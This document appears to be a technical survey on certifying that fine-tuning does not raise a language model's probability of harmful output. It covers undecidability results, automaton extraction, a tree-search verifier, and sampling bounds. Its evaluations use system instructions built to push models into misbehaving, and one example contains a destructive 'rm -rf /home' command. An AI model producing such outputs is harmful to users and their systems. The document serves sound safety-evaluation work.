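Transformers, the networks behind current chat models, use attention instead of a single running memory. Each layer gives every token a weighted average of vectors from other tokens. In softmax attention, every token gets some weight. Theorists often study hard attention instead, in which the highest-scoring token gets all the weight or tied tokens share it. According to *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026), results about what transformers can compute depend on the kind of attention, the precision, how the model encodes positions, and whether it can write out intermediate reasoning. So none of the results below automatically applies to a deployed model.

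Most of them concern a transformer that reads a text w, computes a score s(w), and accepts w if the score is positive. The emptiness problem is to decide whether the transformer accepts any text, which amounts to deciding whether a guarantee holds for every prompt. Suppose the models can answer a prompt only with "!" (harmful) or "." (safe). The base model always gives "!" probability 1/2. The tuned model gives "!" the score s(w) and "." the score 0, so its probability of "!" is above 1/2 exactly when the transformer accepts w. The guarantee therefore holds for every prompt exactly when the transformer accepts no text.

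Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, proved that emptiness (whether a transformer accepts no text at all) is undecidable for transformers with hard attention and a rich encoding of positions. It remains undecidable if the number of bits per value grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, proved the same for transformers with only two layers of softmax attention and no information about word order. Such a transformer can check whether the numbers of a's, b's and c's in a text satisfy a polynomial equation. No algorithm can decide whether any given equation of this kind has a whole-number solution, so none can decide whether any given transformer of this kind accepts some text.

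These proofs use ever longer texts and numerical precision that grows with text length. Fixing the precision makes the problem decidable, but Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that solving it can still take exponential time, even on a machine that always guesses correctly when it has a choice.

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that emptiness and equality are both EXPSPACE-complete for transformers in which each position attends to one other position. This means that an algorithm needs memory exponential in the transformer's size. A small transformer can check that a text contains the numbers 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on in order, because it can check each number by attending only to the previous one. Bergsträßer and colleagues stack such sequences in rows to make the transformer check the history of a computation that uses exponential memory.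 For a transformer whose size is polynomial in n, the shortest accepted text can have at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols. At n = 10, that is more than 10³⁰⁸, far beyond any context window.

Fixed precision also turns these networks into finite-state machines, so the algorithms for automata apply in principle. But a recurrent network whose hidden state holds 1,000 16-bit numbers can have 2^16,000 states, and an automaton equivalent to a transformer can be doubly exponentially larger than the transformer.

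Undecidability is therefore probably not the main obstacle for real models. For softmax transformers whose weights and size stay fixed, *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports only one known construction that can run arbitrary programs. It is exponentially slower than the program it runs and, unlike any deployed model, it needs precision that grows in proportion to the program's running time.

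### What a length cap and finite precision leave

If output length is capped, there are only finitely many outputs, and finite precision makes the probability of each one an exact fraction. Every comparison is then decidable for a fixed prompt, because a procedure can list the outputs, query the oracle about each one, and compare or add the fractions. If prompt length is also capped, the same procedure can cover every prompt.

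The list has up to about |V|ᴸ outputs, where |V| is the vocabulary size and L is the length cap. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives typical vocabulary sizes of 10⁴ to 10⁵ tokens. For answers of 100 tokens, about a paragraph, that makes 10⁴⁰⁰ to 10⁵⁰⁰ outputs.

With finite precision, a guarantee may also depend on how the computer does the arithmetic. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. Feng and Stiller (2026) measured a related effect in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on made-up secrets and tested 48 combinations of secret and model version, each on the same 4,096 prompts. They ran the prompts once in batches of eight and once individually, always taking the most likely token. The secret leaked in at least one run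 in 2,658 cases, and in 342 of those it leaked in only one run. For one of the 48 combinations, the overall verdict changed from leaking to safe. Repeating the individual runs in the same order gave identical outputs, so an exact guarantee would have to fix the execution conditions as well as the weights.

### A hard comparison between two trivial models

Listing every output is infeasible, though a better algorithm might not have to. For the total comparison, there is strong evidence that no algorithm is fast in every case, even if both models are trivial.

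Let M1 write a 1 followed by n random bits, and let M0 write a 0 followed by n random bits. Take any logical formula that accepts or rejects strings x of n bits, and define D as follows:

- 1x is in D if the formula accepts x.
- 0x is in D if x begins with 0.

Half of all strings begin with 0, so

M1(D) = (number of strings the formula accepts) / 2ⁿ

M0(D) = 1/2

The total comparison therefore holds exactly when the formula accepts at most half of all strings. For n = 3, the formula "(x₁ or x₂) and x₃" accepts three of the eight strings, so M1(D) is 3/8 and the comparison holds. The formula "x₁ or x₂" accepts six, so the comparison fails. For n = 300, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ strings, and no known method can efficiently count the accepted strings for every formula.

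This makes the total comparison PP-hard. PP is the class of problems equivalent to deciding whether more than half of a fast program's random runs output yes. A polynomial-time algorithm for any PP-hard problem could be used to solve every problem in NP and count the solutions. The proof needs unrestricted formulas. Feng and Stiller cite a 2021 result by Shyan Akmal and Ryan Williams on formulas that are lists of conditions with at most three variables each. An algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether more than half of all strings satisfy such a formula, although finding a single string that satisfies it is NP-complete.

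All the difficulty here comes from the oracle. Both models generate each bit independently of the earlier ones, and if a small automaton recognised D, we could compute both totals by solving a few linear equations. But a neural classifier can encode any such formula, so nobody can rule out this difficulty for black-box oracles in general.

As in the finite-state case, it doesn't help if fine-tuning changes the model only slightly. Suppose the tuned model starts with a 1 with probability 0.501 and the base model does so with probability 0.499. If the formula accepts a share p of all strings, then

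M1(D) − M0(D) = 0.002 × (p − 1/2)

The sign of the difference still depends on whether p is above 1/2, even though no output has become more than about 1.004 times as likely. But the difference is never more than 0.001, so allowing a margin of that much would settle the question immediately.

With a length cap, the stringwise comparison is easier than the total one, the reverse of the finite-state case without a cap. A violation is a single output that we can check by running both models and the oracle once, so the stringwise problem is in coNP. In the original example, M0 never writes a 1 first, so the stringwise comparison fails if the formula accepts any string, whereas the total comparison requires counting the accepted strings.

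The problem also stays hard when the oracle is simple, because the difficulty can be in the model. Feng and Stiller study the probability that a model reveals a secret, with an oracle that only has to recognise one exact string. Their model feeds its random bits into a formula and writes the secret if the formula accepts them. For a single prompt, deciding whether this probability exceeds a fixed threshold between 0 and 1 is PP-complete. Certifying that it never exceeds the threshold for any prompt up to a given length is coNP^PP-complete, so finding the worst prompt would still be a hard search even with a PP solver. With a threshold of zero, the problem is only coNP-complete, because one leak is enough to refute the guarantee.

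The PP-hardness for a single prompt depends on how close the probability can come to the threshold. If the probability always differs from the threshold by at least 1/k, Feng and Stiller show that k² random samples give the right answer at least 86% of the time. In the hard cases, the formula accepts either half of all strings or one string more than half.

Feng and Stiller also identify an architecture for which certifying every prompt is easy. The model always takes the more likely of two possible answer tokens, and has a single attention head (one weighted average) that covers the whole prompt. Its choice depends on the sign of

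β + A/B

where β is a constant and A and B are sums with one term per token of the prompt. Since B is positive, the sign is the same as that of βB + A, which is also a sum with one term per token. The worst prompt is therefore the one in which each token maximises its own term, and nobody has to try the combinations. Earlier layers that mix each token only with its neighbours are also manageable, because the algorithm can work through the prompt while keeping track of the last few tokens.

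This no longer works with a second head, because the sign then depends on β + A₁/B₁ + A₂/B₂. Clearing the denominators leaves products of sums, so the best choice for one token depends on the others. Feng and Stiller prove that this case is coNP-complete, as is the case of two successive layers with one head each, where each head covers the whole prompt. Large language models have dozens of layers with many heads. Even the easy case is polynomial only for a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, keeping track of the last three tokens already means 10¹⁵ combinations.

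### Replacing the network with an automaton

Finite-state models are easier to compare than neural networks, so one could extract an automaton from each network and compare the automata. At least three methods can extract such automata.

Spectral learning starts from a table called a Hankel matrix. It has a row for each possible opening p and a column for each possible ending s, and each entry is the probability f(ps) of the combined text. Suppose a model writes only a's and stops with probability 1/2 at each step:

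| Opening | Followed by nothing | Followed by a |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| a | 1/4 | 1/8 |

The second row is half the first, so every row is a multiple of a single row and the matrix has rank 1. The rank of the full, infinite matrix equals the smallest number of states a weighted automaton needs to compute f, so one state is enough here. To find the weight of writing an a, we insert an extra a between each opening and ending. This halves every entry, so the weight is 1/2.

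For a larger model, the method uses the singular value decomposition to break a finite part of the matrix into rank-one pieces, ordered by size. Keeping only the r largest pieces gives an automaton with r states, and the pieces left out determine the error. Some of the automaton's weights may be negative, so it may not define a proper probability distribution.

Active learning builds the automaton from the answers to queries. In Dana Angluin's standard scheme for regular languages, a learner asks a teacher whether particular strings belong to the language. The learner uses the answers to propose an automaton, and the teacher either confirms it or gives a counterexample. For a probabilistic automaton, the learner asks for next-token probabilities instead, and merges two prefixes into one state if their predictions agree on every continuation tried so far.

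A learner can get the probabilities it needs by running the network, but confirming the automaton means deciding whether it equals the network, which is undecidable for the recurrent networks above. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) notes that it is often impossible to simulate such a teacher in practice. The usual substitute is to look for counterexamples in random samples. In Chen and colleagues' example, a learner would propose the correct one-state automaton if the program never halts. It would almost certainly propose the same automaton if the program halts at step 1,000, because it could detect the difference only by testing an opening of exactly 1,000 a's, which the network writes on average once in 2^1,000 attempts.

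The third method is to sample many outputs from the network and train a hidden Markov model on them. With h hidden states and a vocabulary of size |V|, the model has about h² + h|V| parameters, or about 100 million for 1,000 states and 100,000 tokens. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) reports that earlier researchers distilled such models from large language models to control the text they generate. Training from a random start often works poorly, so *Scaling Up Probabilistic Circuits by Latent Variable Distillation* (2022) uses BERT, another network, to set the initial hidden states. It clusters the vectors that BERT computes for short stretches of text, treats each cluster as a hidden state, and then adjusts the model to make the training texts as likely as possible. The model processes at most 32 tokens at a time.

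The total comparison is easy for the resulting models, but they may match poorly on harmful texts. Fitting mainly improves the match on common texts, and a model that almost always refuses produces very few harmful texts to learn from.

### A reduction for one layer of attention

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to extract automata with a proven error bound. It rewrites one layer of softmax attention as a recurrent network, then applies spectral learning to that network.

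Attention computes a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors vⱼ. The weight of token j is e^(q·kⱼ), where q is a query vector computed from the last token and kⱼ is a key vector for token j:

attention = Σ vⱼ·e^(q·kⱼ) / Σ e^(q·kⱼ)

A recurrent network can compute this by keeping two running sums, one for the numerator and one for the denominator. The published formulas divide by the denominator twice, which can be fixed by leaving out the second division. The construction also assumes a fixed query q, but q depends on the last token the network reads. With a single layer and no positional encoding, the network could keep separate sums for each possible last token. In deeper models the query depends on the whole text, so no short list of sums is enough.

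Even a single attention layer can compute a function that no finite automaton reproduces exactly. Suppose a text consists of a start token with value 1 followed by n a's with value 0, and attention weights them all equally. The output is 1/(n + 1), so the table's entry for an opening with i a's and an ending with j a's is 1/(i + j + 1). This table is the Hilbert matrix, which has infinite rank, while a finite automaton can only produce a table of finite rank. But it is easy to approximate. For openings and endings of up to nine a's, five states reproduce the matrix with an error below 0.00001.

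Agarwal and colleagues prove that spectral learning is exact on texts up to a chosen length θ if the matrix has rank r. Otherwise, the error on each text is at most a polynomial factor times the error in the matrix. This bound is weak when there are many texts, because the errors can add up. Errors of 10⁻¹⁰ on each of 10¹⁰ texts can total 1, which is the combined probability of all texts.

The matrix has one row for each opening of up to θ tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and θ = 2, it has about 10¹⁰ rows and as many columns, so filling it would take 10²⁰ runs of the network. Agarwal and colleagues call the exponential amount of computation a fundamental bottleneck and have not tried the method on real transformers.

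They also propose a test of whether an unknown model, seen only through samples, is close to a known automaton. Their measure of distance is twice the total variation distance. The test works as follows:

1. Choose a length θ such that longer outputs have a total probability below ε/3 in the automaton.
2. Draw samples from the model, and reject if more than a share ε/3 of them are longer than θ.
3. Run a standard test for finite distributions on the remaining samples.

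The test in step 3 only separates distances below ε/3 from those above ε, so models in between can pass or fail. The theorem claims that the test accepts every model with a distance below ε and rejects every model with a distance above ε, but no test can distinguish distances that finely from a finite sample.

The formula for θ also appears to be wrong. For a one-state automaton that continues with probability 0.99 at each step, and ε = 0.1, it gives θ = 1, but 98% of the probability belongs to longer outputs. The correct value is 338. Correcting the formula makes the test even less practical, because the number of samples grows almost in proportion to the number of possible outputs up to length θ. Even with θ = 10, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would require about 10⁴⁸ samples.

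### When a proof about the automata carries over

Suppose we have extracted an automaton A0 from M0 and A1 from M1, and each defines a proper probability distribution. Let t0 and t1 be the total variation distances between the networks and their automata. By definition, no set of outputs differs in probability by more than these distances, so

M1(D) ≤ A1(D) + t1

M0(D) ≥ A0(D) − t0

The total comparison for the networks therefore follows if

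A1(D) + t1 ≤ A0(D) − t0

Suppose the automata give D a probability of 0.10 before fine-tuning and 0.04 after. If both errors are 0.02, the condition is 0.06 ≤ 0.08, and the guarantee carries over. If both errors are 0.04, the condition becomes 0.08 ≤ 0.06 and fails, even though the tuned model may well be safer.

The two errors must add up to no more than the drop in harmful probability, which cannot exceed A0(D). This rules out the method for models that rarely produce harmful outputs. If the base model's harmful probability is 0.004, as Kapoor and colleagues estimated for Qwen2.5-7B on plain requests, the two automata can have a combined error of at most about 0.004, even if fine-tuning removes every harmful output. If A0(D) is smaller than t0, the right-hand side is negative and the condition cannot hold. A small total variation distance is even less useful for the stringwise comparison,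 because a single rare output can become thousands of times more likely while barely changing the distance.

The errors themselves are easier to estimate than Agarwal and colleagues' test suggests, at least for someone who can compute the network's probabilities. For a network M and its automaton A, the distance t equals the average of

max(0, 1 − A(w)/M(w))

over outputs w drawn from M. About 15,000 samples are enough to put an upper limit on t that is 0.01 above the sample average, with 95% confidence. But the same 15,000 samples, passed to the oracle, give an equally tight limit on M(D) without any automaton. The detour pays off only if a developer wants to check many different disallowed sets, because a single limit on t covers all of them at once.

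## Can the harmful probability of a real model be bounded by searching its outputs?

Yes, a search can bound the harmful probability if the model's answers are short. A program can explore the possible outputs, starting with the most likely, and stop at any time with sound upper and lower bounds. When harmful outputs are common, these bounds can be narrow enough to compare two models. They are far too wide for that when the base model almost always refuses and its answers are a paragraph or longer.

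### What a partial search proves

The possible answers to a prompt form a tree that starts from the empty answer and adds one token at each branch. A program can explore only a tiny part of this tree.

At any moment in the search, the total probability of 1 splits into three parts. H belongs to answers that the oracle has judged harmful, S to answers that it has judged harmless, and R to everything still unresolved. As before, the range has to allow for R being entirely harmless or entirely harmful:

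H ≤ M(D) ≤ H + R = 1 − S

Finding harmful answers raises the lower bound, and finding harmless ones brings down the upper bound.

BEAVER, the verifier that Wadhwa and colleagues built, stores the explored part of the tree as a "token trie", in which answers with the same opening share a path. The current endpoints of the trie make up the "frontier". BEAVER starts with the empty answer as its only endpoint and repeats two steps:

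1. Select the unresolved endpoint with the highest probability.
2. If it is a complete answer, ask the oracle about it and add its probability to H or S. If it is unfinished, run the model once on it (a forward pass) and replace it with all its one-token continuations.

Replacing an endpoint with its continuations leaves the bounds unchanged, because the continuations' probabilities sum to the endpoint's. Each oracle verdict narrows the range by moving probability out of R. The range therefore never widens, and it is valid whenever the search stops.

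In the example with terminal commands mentioned earlier, a user asks for a list of all files, and any answer containing "rm" or "chmod" is harmful. The search goes as follows:

| Forward passes so far | What the search has just found | H | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First tokens: "ls" 0.60, "echo" 0.15, "rm" 0.12, others 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | "ls -la" (0.30) and "ls" (0.18) are harmless | 0 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
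| 7 | "echo ~" (0.10) is harmless | 0 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 8 | "rm -rf /home" (0.09) is harmful | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.33 |

The harmful probability is therefore between 0.09 and 0.42. The search stops here because it ignores endpoints with a probability at or below its tolerance of 0.08. The tolerance applies to each endpoint separately, so the range can be much wider than 0.08, and here the eight ignored endpoints add up to 0.33. Four of them are already complete answers, and checking those with the oracle would narrow the range to between 0.12 and 0.34 without running the model again.

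### Why no verifier needs fewer forward passes

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that, among verifiers that start from the empty answer and expand one opening per forward pass, BEAVER reaches any given tolerance in the fewest possible passes. The proof relies on the fact that adding tokens to an opening never makes it more likely.

Every verifier must expand all unfinished openings whose probability is above the tolerance. If it stops without expanding one, either that opening or a shorter beginning of it is still an endpoint. The shorter beginning is at least as likely, so either way an endpoint above the tolerance remains and the verifier has stopped too soon. BEAVER expands only these openings, because it works in descending order of probability. The example has eight of them, so BEAVER makes eight passes.

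The theorem does not establish which order narrows the range fastest. If one endpoint has probability 0.30 and thousands of continuations, while another has probability 0.20 and nearly always ends at the next token, BEAVER expands the first. That pass resolves almost none of the probability, while a pass on the second would resolve nearly 0.20. Wadhwa and colleagues tried two other selection rules with the same stopping condition. Both needed more passes (1.3 to 2.4 times as many), but on the coding task they certified 6 to 19 more prompts out of 300 as safe.

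To save memory, BEAVER keeps at most 500 continuations per endpoint and 10,000 unresolved endpoints. It counts the probability of everything it discards as unresolved, so the bounds stay sound. On the two harder tasks below, these limits widened the range between the bounds by about 0.02.

### What happened on real models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight chat models with 4 to 70 billion parameters: two from the Qwen3 family, Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B. The tasks were to complete an email address from the Enron corpus, continue a C or C++ program from just before a line known to be insecure, and finish a toxic sentence. Each task had 300 prompts, all with system instructions that pushed the model to misbehave. The researchers called a prompt "risky" if its harmful probability was above 10% and "safe" otherwise, which is a lenient definition of safe.

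The verdicts below combine the results for all five models.

| | Email addresses | Insecure code | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length cap | 16 tokens | 32 tokens | 32 tokens |
| Certified risky | 51% | 39% | 65% |
| Certified safe | 43% | 14% | 15% |
| Undecided | 6% | 46% | 21% |
| Average width of the range, by model | 0.004 to 0.043 | about 0.25 (Qwen3-4B) | 0.22 to 0.39 |
| Forward passes per prompt | 19 | 1,139 | 538 |
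| Time per prompt | 3.5 seconds | 133 seconds | 123 seconds |

The times are for 32 prompts running at once. A full set of 300 prompts took less than 25 minutes on one H100 graphics processor, or on two H100s for the 70-billion-parameter model.

The baseline was a verifier that samples complete answers and adds the probability of each new one to H or S. Its bounds are also sound, but they don't tighten when it draws the same answer again. On toxic text, BEAVER certified prompts as risky 7.6 times as often as the sampling verifier did, with less than a quarter of the forward passes. On code, the ratio was only 1.2. On email addresses, the two methods reached almost the same verdicts, although sampling took 13 times as many passes. Part of the large gain on toxic text probably comes from BEAVER counting a toxic opening as soon as it appears, while the sampling verifier counts only the one complete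 answer it has drawn.

The search can classify an unfinished answer as harmful, but not as safe, because a harmless opening can still turn harmful later. It therefore has to follow safe answers to the end, including the many different wordings of a refusal.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before answering. They sampled 50 chains for each of ten toxic prompts and bounded the harmful probability of the answer that followed each chain. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, 301 chains contained a decision to refuse, but BEAVER could certify the answer as safe after only one of them. For a reasoning version of Qwen-14B, it could do so after 45 of 103 such chains.

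A stricter tolerance narrows the range slowly. For Qwen3-4B on the coding task, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduced the average width from 0.393 to 0.153 and increased the number of forward passes from 219 to 6,126.

Less random decoding settings help much more. The results above are for temperature 1 with no tokens excluded. With temperature 0.7 and a choice among at most 20 likely tokens per step, the average width on the coding task fell to 0.011, and the number of undecided prompts fell from 144 to 9 out of 300. A company that fixes these settings on its own servers could verify them directly, but the result would not cover someone who downloads the weights and chooses other settings.

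The bounds are also only as exact as the probabilities the software reports. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated a run with identical settings, 3 to 6 of the 300 verdicts changed because the software returned slightly different probabilities.

### Searching only for harm

A search that looks only for harmful answers gives a lower bound on the harmful probability but no upper bound. Nazeri and colleagues use the model's internal state to steer such a search towards branches that seem likely to become harmful. The bound holds even if the steering is wrong, because it counts only answers that the oracle has flagged, at their true probabilities.

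The experiments used three small open models and single prompts that asked for help with crimes or dangerous substances. With a budget of about 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, so it could not rule out a harmful probability of zero and gave only upper limits of 4% to 28%, with 95% confidence. In all but two settings, the guided search found harmful answers and proved lower bounds on that probability between about 10⁻³⁴ and 10⁻⁶.

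Most of these lower bounds have little practical meaning. A neural model gives almost every text some probability above zero, so a bound of 10⁻³⁴ adds almost no information. The highest bound, 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, means at least one harmful answer in about 750,000, which could matter for a popular service. The harmful answers may be more useful than the bounds, since developers can train against them.

A low lower bound on the harmful probability is not evidence that a model is safe. If the bound is one in a million, the true probability could still be 90%. A search that finds no harmful outputs gives a bound of zero, which holds for every model. Wadhwa and colleagues reimplemented the method and ran it on 50 prompts for each of two tasks and two models, with a budget matched to BEAVER's. It certified 6 to 20 prompts as risky in each case, compared with 8 to 47 for BEAVER, and could not certify any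 as safe.

Lower bounds can be close to the true value when the disallowed outputs are all similar. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measures how likely a model is to reproduce a passage from its training data with a few tokens changed. Even if only two tokens of a 50-token passage may differ, there are more than 10¹² possible near-copies. The method keeps the 20 most likely openings at each step, extends them, and adds up the probabilities of the near-copies it finds at the end.

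For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, this search gave a lower bound of about 0.01 on the probability that Llama 2 7B produces a near-copy. That is 89% of the estimate from 10,000 samples, and it took about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. The method works because a model that has memorised a passage assigns high probability to near-copies of it, but dangerous advice usually has no single text for the search to target.

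### Measuring harm in a cut-down tree

Another approach is to prune the tree and calculate the exact probability of harmful output in what remains. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, keep only the most likely tokens at each step, stopping when these cover a chosen share of the probability or reach a maximum number. All other tokens lead to a single end state that stands for the unexplored text. A standard model checker, a program that verifies properties of systems with finitely many states, then computes the probability of an unwanted output.

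Kapoor and colleagues use the same kind of tree to measure what they call harmful reachability. At temperature 0, all four models refused all 100 harmful requests, so a test based only on the most likely answer would have given them the same score. But the harmful probability in the cut-down trees ranged from 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.211 for Mistral-7B.

These figures leave out any harmful outputs in the discarded branches, so they are not upper bounds. In some tests the tree has only two tokens per step and eight steps, which gives at most 256 openings. An AI judge then decides whether each eight-token fragment is harmful. An opening that sounds compliant may still lead to a harmless answer, so the figures are not strict lower bounds on the probability of a harmful complete answer either.

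Harmful reachability is still useful for ranking prompts. Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 540 prompts per model and had a different classifier judge them. The rank correlation between harmful reachability and the observed rate of harm was between 0.53 and 0.73.

### Comparing the base model with the tuned model

To compare two models, run the search on each with the same prompt, oracle, length cap and decoding settings. Let H0 and R0 be the base model's harmful and unresolved probability, and H1 and R1 the tuned model's. There are three possible results:

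- If H1 + R1 ≤ H0, the harmful probability has not increased, because the highest possible value for the tuned model is no higher than the lowest possible value for the base model.
- If H1 > H0 + R0, the harmful probability has increased.
- Otherwise, the comparison is undecided.

Here is an example of each:

| Base model: H0, R0 | Base model's range | Tuned model: H1, R1 | Tuned model's range | Result |
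|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12, 0.18 | 0.12 to 0.30 | 0.03, 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 | No increase |
| 0.01, 0.04 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.08, 0.20 | 0.08 to 0.28 | Increase of more than 0.03, or exactly 0.03 |
| 0.12, 0.18 | 0.12 to 0.30 | 0.03, 0.12 | 0.03 to 0.15 | Undecided |

In the last row, the tuned model's true value could be 0.15 and the base model's 0.12, so fine-tuning may have raised the harmful probability even though the search found much less harm in the tuned model. If the guarantee allows a margin δ, the condition becomes H1 + R1 ≤ H0 + δ, and this pair would pass with δ = 0.03.

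R0 does not appear in the condition for "no increase", so the two models need different searches. For the base model, the search only has to find harmful outputs with as much total probability as possible, and a guided search like that of Nazeri and colleagues could help. For the tuned model, the search has to confirm that nearly all the probability is on harmless outputs, which is the slow part.

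No published study seems to have run a sound verifier on a model before and after fine-tuning in order to compare the two. But the averages that Wadhwa and colleagues report for different models show what such a comparison could detect. Subtracting their bounds on harmless output from 1 gives these ranges for the average harmful probability over the 300 prompts of a task:

| Task | Model | Average harmful probability |
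|---|---|---|
| Toxic text | Gemma-3-12B | 0.683 to 0.969 |
| Toxic text | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.214 to 0.434 |
| Toxic text | Qwen3-4B | 0.092 to 0.316 |
| Email addresses | Qwen3-4B | 0.483 to 0.487 |
| Email addresses | Gemma-3-12B | 0.464 to 0.473 |

If Qwen3-4B were a fine-tuned version of Gemma, the toxicity results would prove that the average had fallen. The comparison would be undecided if it were a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, because those two models' ranges overlap. On email addresses, the ranges are narrow enough to separate Gemma from Qwen3-4B, although their averages differ by at most 0.023.

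Gross and colleagues happened to test a real before-and-after pair, Mistral-7B and Genstruct-7B. Genstruct-7B is a fine-tune of Mistral-7B-v0.1, according to the model page of *Genstruct-7B-mlx*, a copy converted by mitkox. They calculated the probability that the next five tokens after "The player won because" would lean towards male terms, which was 0.0365 for Mistral and 0.0224 for Genstruct.

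Both figures are lower bounds, because the search kept only about 80% of the probability at each step. Over five steps, that can leave as little as 0.8⁵, or 33%, and less where the limit of 15 tokens per step applied. Counting the unexplored text could easily turn the apparent decrease into an increase.

### Why rare harms and long answers defeat the method

The condition for "no increase" is equivalent to R1 ≤ H0 − H1. Since H0 is at most M0(D), the condition can hold only if the tuned model's unresolved probability, R1, is no larger than the base model's harmful probability, M0(D). The safer the base model, the more of the tuned model's output probability the search has to resolve.

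If the base model's harmful probability is 0.004, as for Qwen2.5-7B in the earlier example, R1 can be at most 0.004. On the coding task, the most thorough search by Wadhwa and colleagues left an average probability of 0.153 unresolved for Qwen3-4B. If the unresolved probability kept shrinking at the same rate, reaching 0.004 would take about 2 billion forward passes for one prompt, or roughly three months at the average speed of their tests.

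The method can't even show that a model is no worse than an exact copy of itself. The two searches would give the same H and R, and H + R ≤ H holds only if R is zero. The same problem arises when fine-tuning changes a model only slightly. The unexplored parts of the two trees are then probably almost identical, but the bounds must cover the case where an unexplored opening always leads to harm in the tuned model and never in the base model.

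Long answers make R1 larger because the probability of any single answer shrinks with every token. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole text falls below 0.001 after 66 tokens. A search with a tolerance of 0.001 would stop before it completed any answer that long. If all answers were at least that long, S would stay at zero and the upper bound would stay at 1.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure the spread of a model's outputs with a "branching factor" B, the effective number of choices per token. An answer of N tokens therefore has about Bᴺ effective variants. With B = 1.2, that is about 340 variants for 32 tokens, 80 million for 100 tokens and 10³⁹ for 500. B usually falls as an answer gets longer, which slows this growth. But they excluded the least likely 10% of the probability at each step, so a search of the full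 distribution would have more variants to cover.

Yang and colleagues also found that training a raw model to be a chat assistant reduces B by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of the answer. The comparison is easiest when M0 is a raw model and M1 is the chat model trained from it, because M1's outputs are more concentrated and M0 probably produces harmful outputs more often. The comparison is much harder when a developer fine-tunes a chat model that already refuses nearly every harmful request, because H0 is then close to zero and R1 must be even smaller.

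## How much can sampling show about two models?

Sampling can show, at a stated confidence, that fine-tuning raised the probability of harmful outputs by no more than a chosen margin. It works for answers of any length because it needs only complete outputs and the oracle's label for each. The number of answers needed depends on how rare harmful ones are. If about 1 in 10,000 answers from each model is harmful, ruling out an increase of another 1 in 10,000 takes about 124,000 answers from each.

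### From a count to a limit

Suppose an evaluator draws n independent answers and the oracle flags x of them. The Clopper–Pearson method finds the highest harmful probability that is still compatible with so low a count. For an upper limit with 95% confidence, it solves this equation for p:

Σ (n choose k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summed over k = 0, …, x

The left side is the probability of at most x harmful answers when the true rate is p. If the true rate were higher than the equation's solution for p, x or fewer harmful answers would occur less than 5% of the time. A matching equation for "at least x" gives a lower limit. Both limits hold for every n, whereas limits based on the normal curve can fail badly when x is small.

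If none of the n answers is harmful, the equation becomes (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so the limit p is about 3/n. A limit of one in a million therefore requires about three million answers, all harmless. Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided version, which allows a 2.5% error on each side and gives a limit of about 3.7/n.

| Harmful answers in 10,000 | Upper limit, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00030 |
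| 1 | 0.00047 |
| 3 | 0.00078 |
| 10 | 0.0017 |

Each harmful answer raises the limit sharply, so an evaluator could cheat by stopping while the limit is low. To prevent this, the evaluator must fix the number of samples, n, in advance or use a method that accounts for early stopping.

### Why two models need a margin

If fine-tuning clearly reduced harm, a separate confidence limit on each model's total rate of harmful answers is enough to show that the rate did not rise. Suppose the oracle flags 50 of 10,000 answers from the base model and 20 of 10,000 from the tuned model. The base model's rate is then at least 0.0037 and the tuned model's is at most 0.0031, each with 97.5% confidence. Both limits hold together with at least 95% confidence, so we can conclude with at least 95% confidence that the tuned model's total rate is lower.

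Sampling cannot reliably show that a fine-tuned model's rate of harmful outputs is no greater than the original's when the two rates are equal, because equal rates lie on the boundary between passing and failing. A test that passes slightly worse models at most 5% of the time also passes equally safe ones at most 5% of the time, however many samples the evaluator draws. If the evaluator allows a margin δ, the test only has to rule out an increase of δ or more.

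For true rates p0 and p1, the number of answers needed from each model is roughly

n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² · [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / (p0 + δ − p1)²

The 1.645 limits wrong passes to 5%, and the 0.842 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of passing a tuned model with rate p1. For equal rates, this gives:

| True rate of both models | Margin | Answers per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1,200 |
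| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 122,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 124,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 12.4 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 12.4 million |

If fine-tuning halved a rate of 1 in 10,000, about 41,000 answers per model would be enough for a margin of 1 in 10,000.

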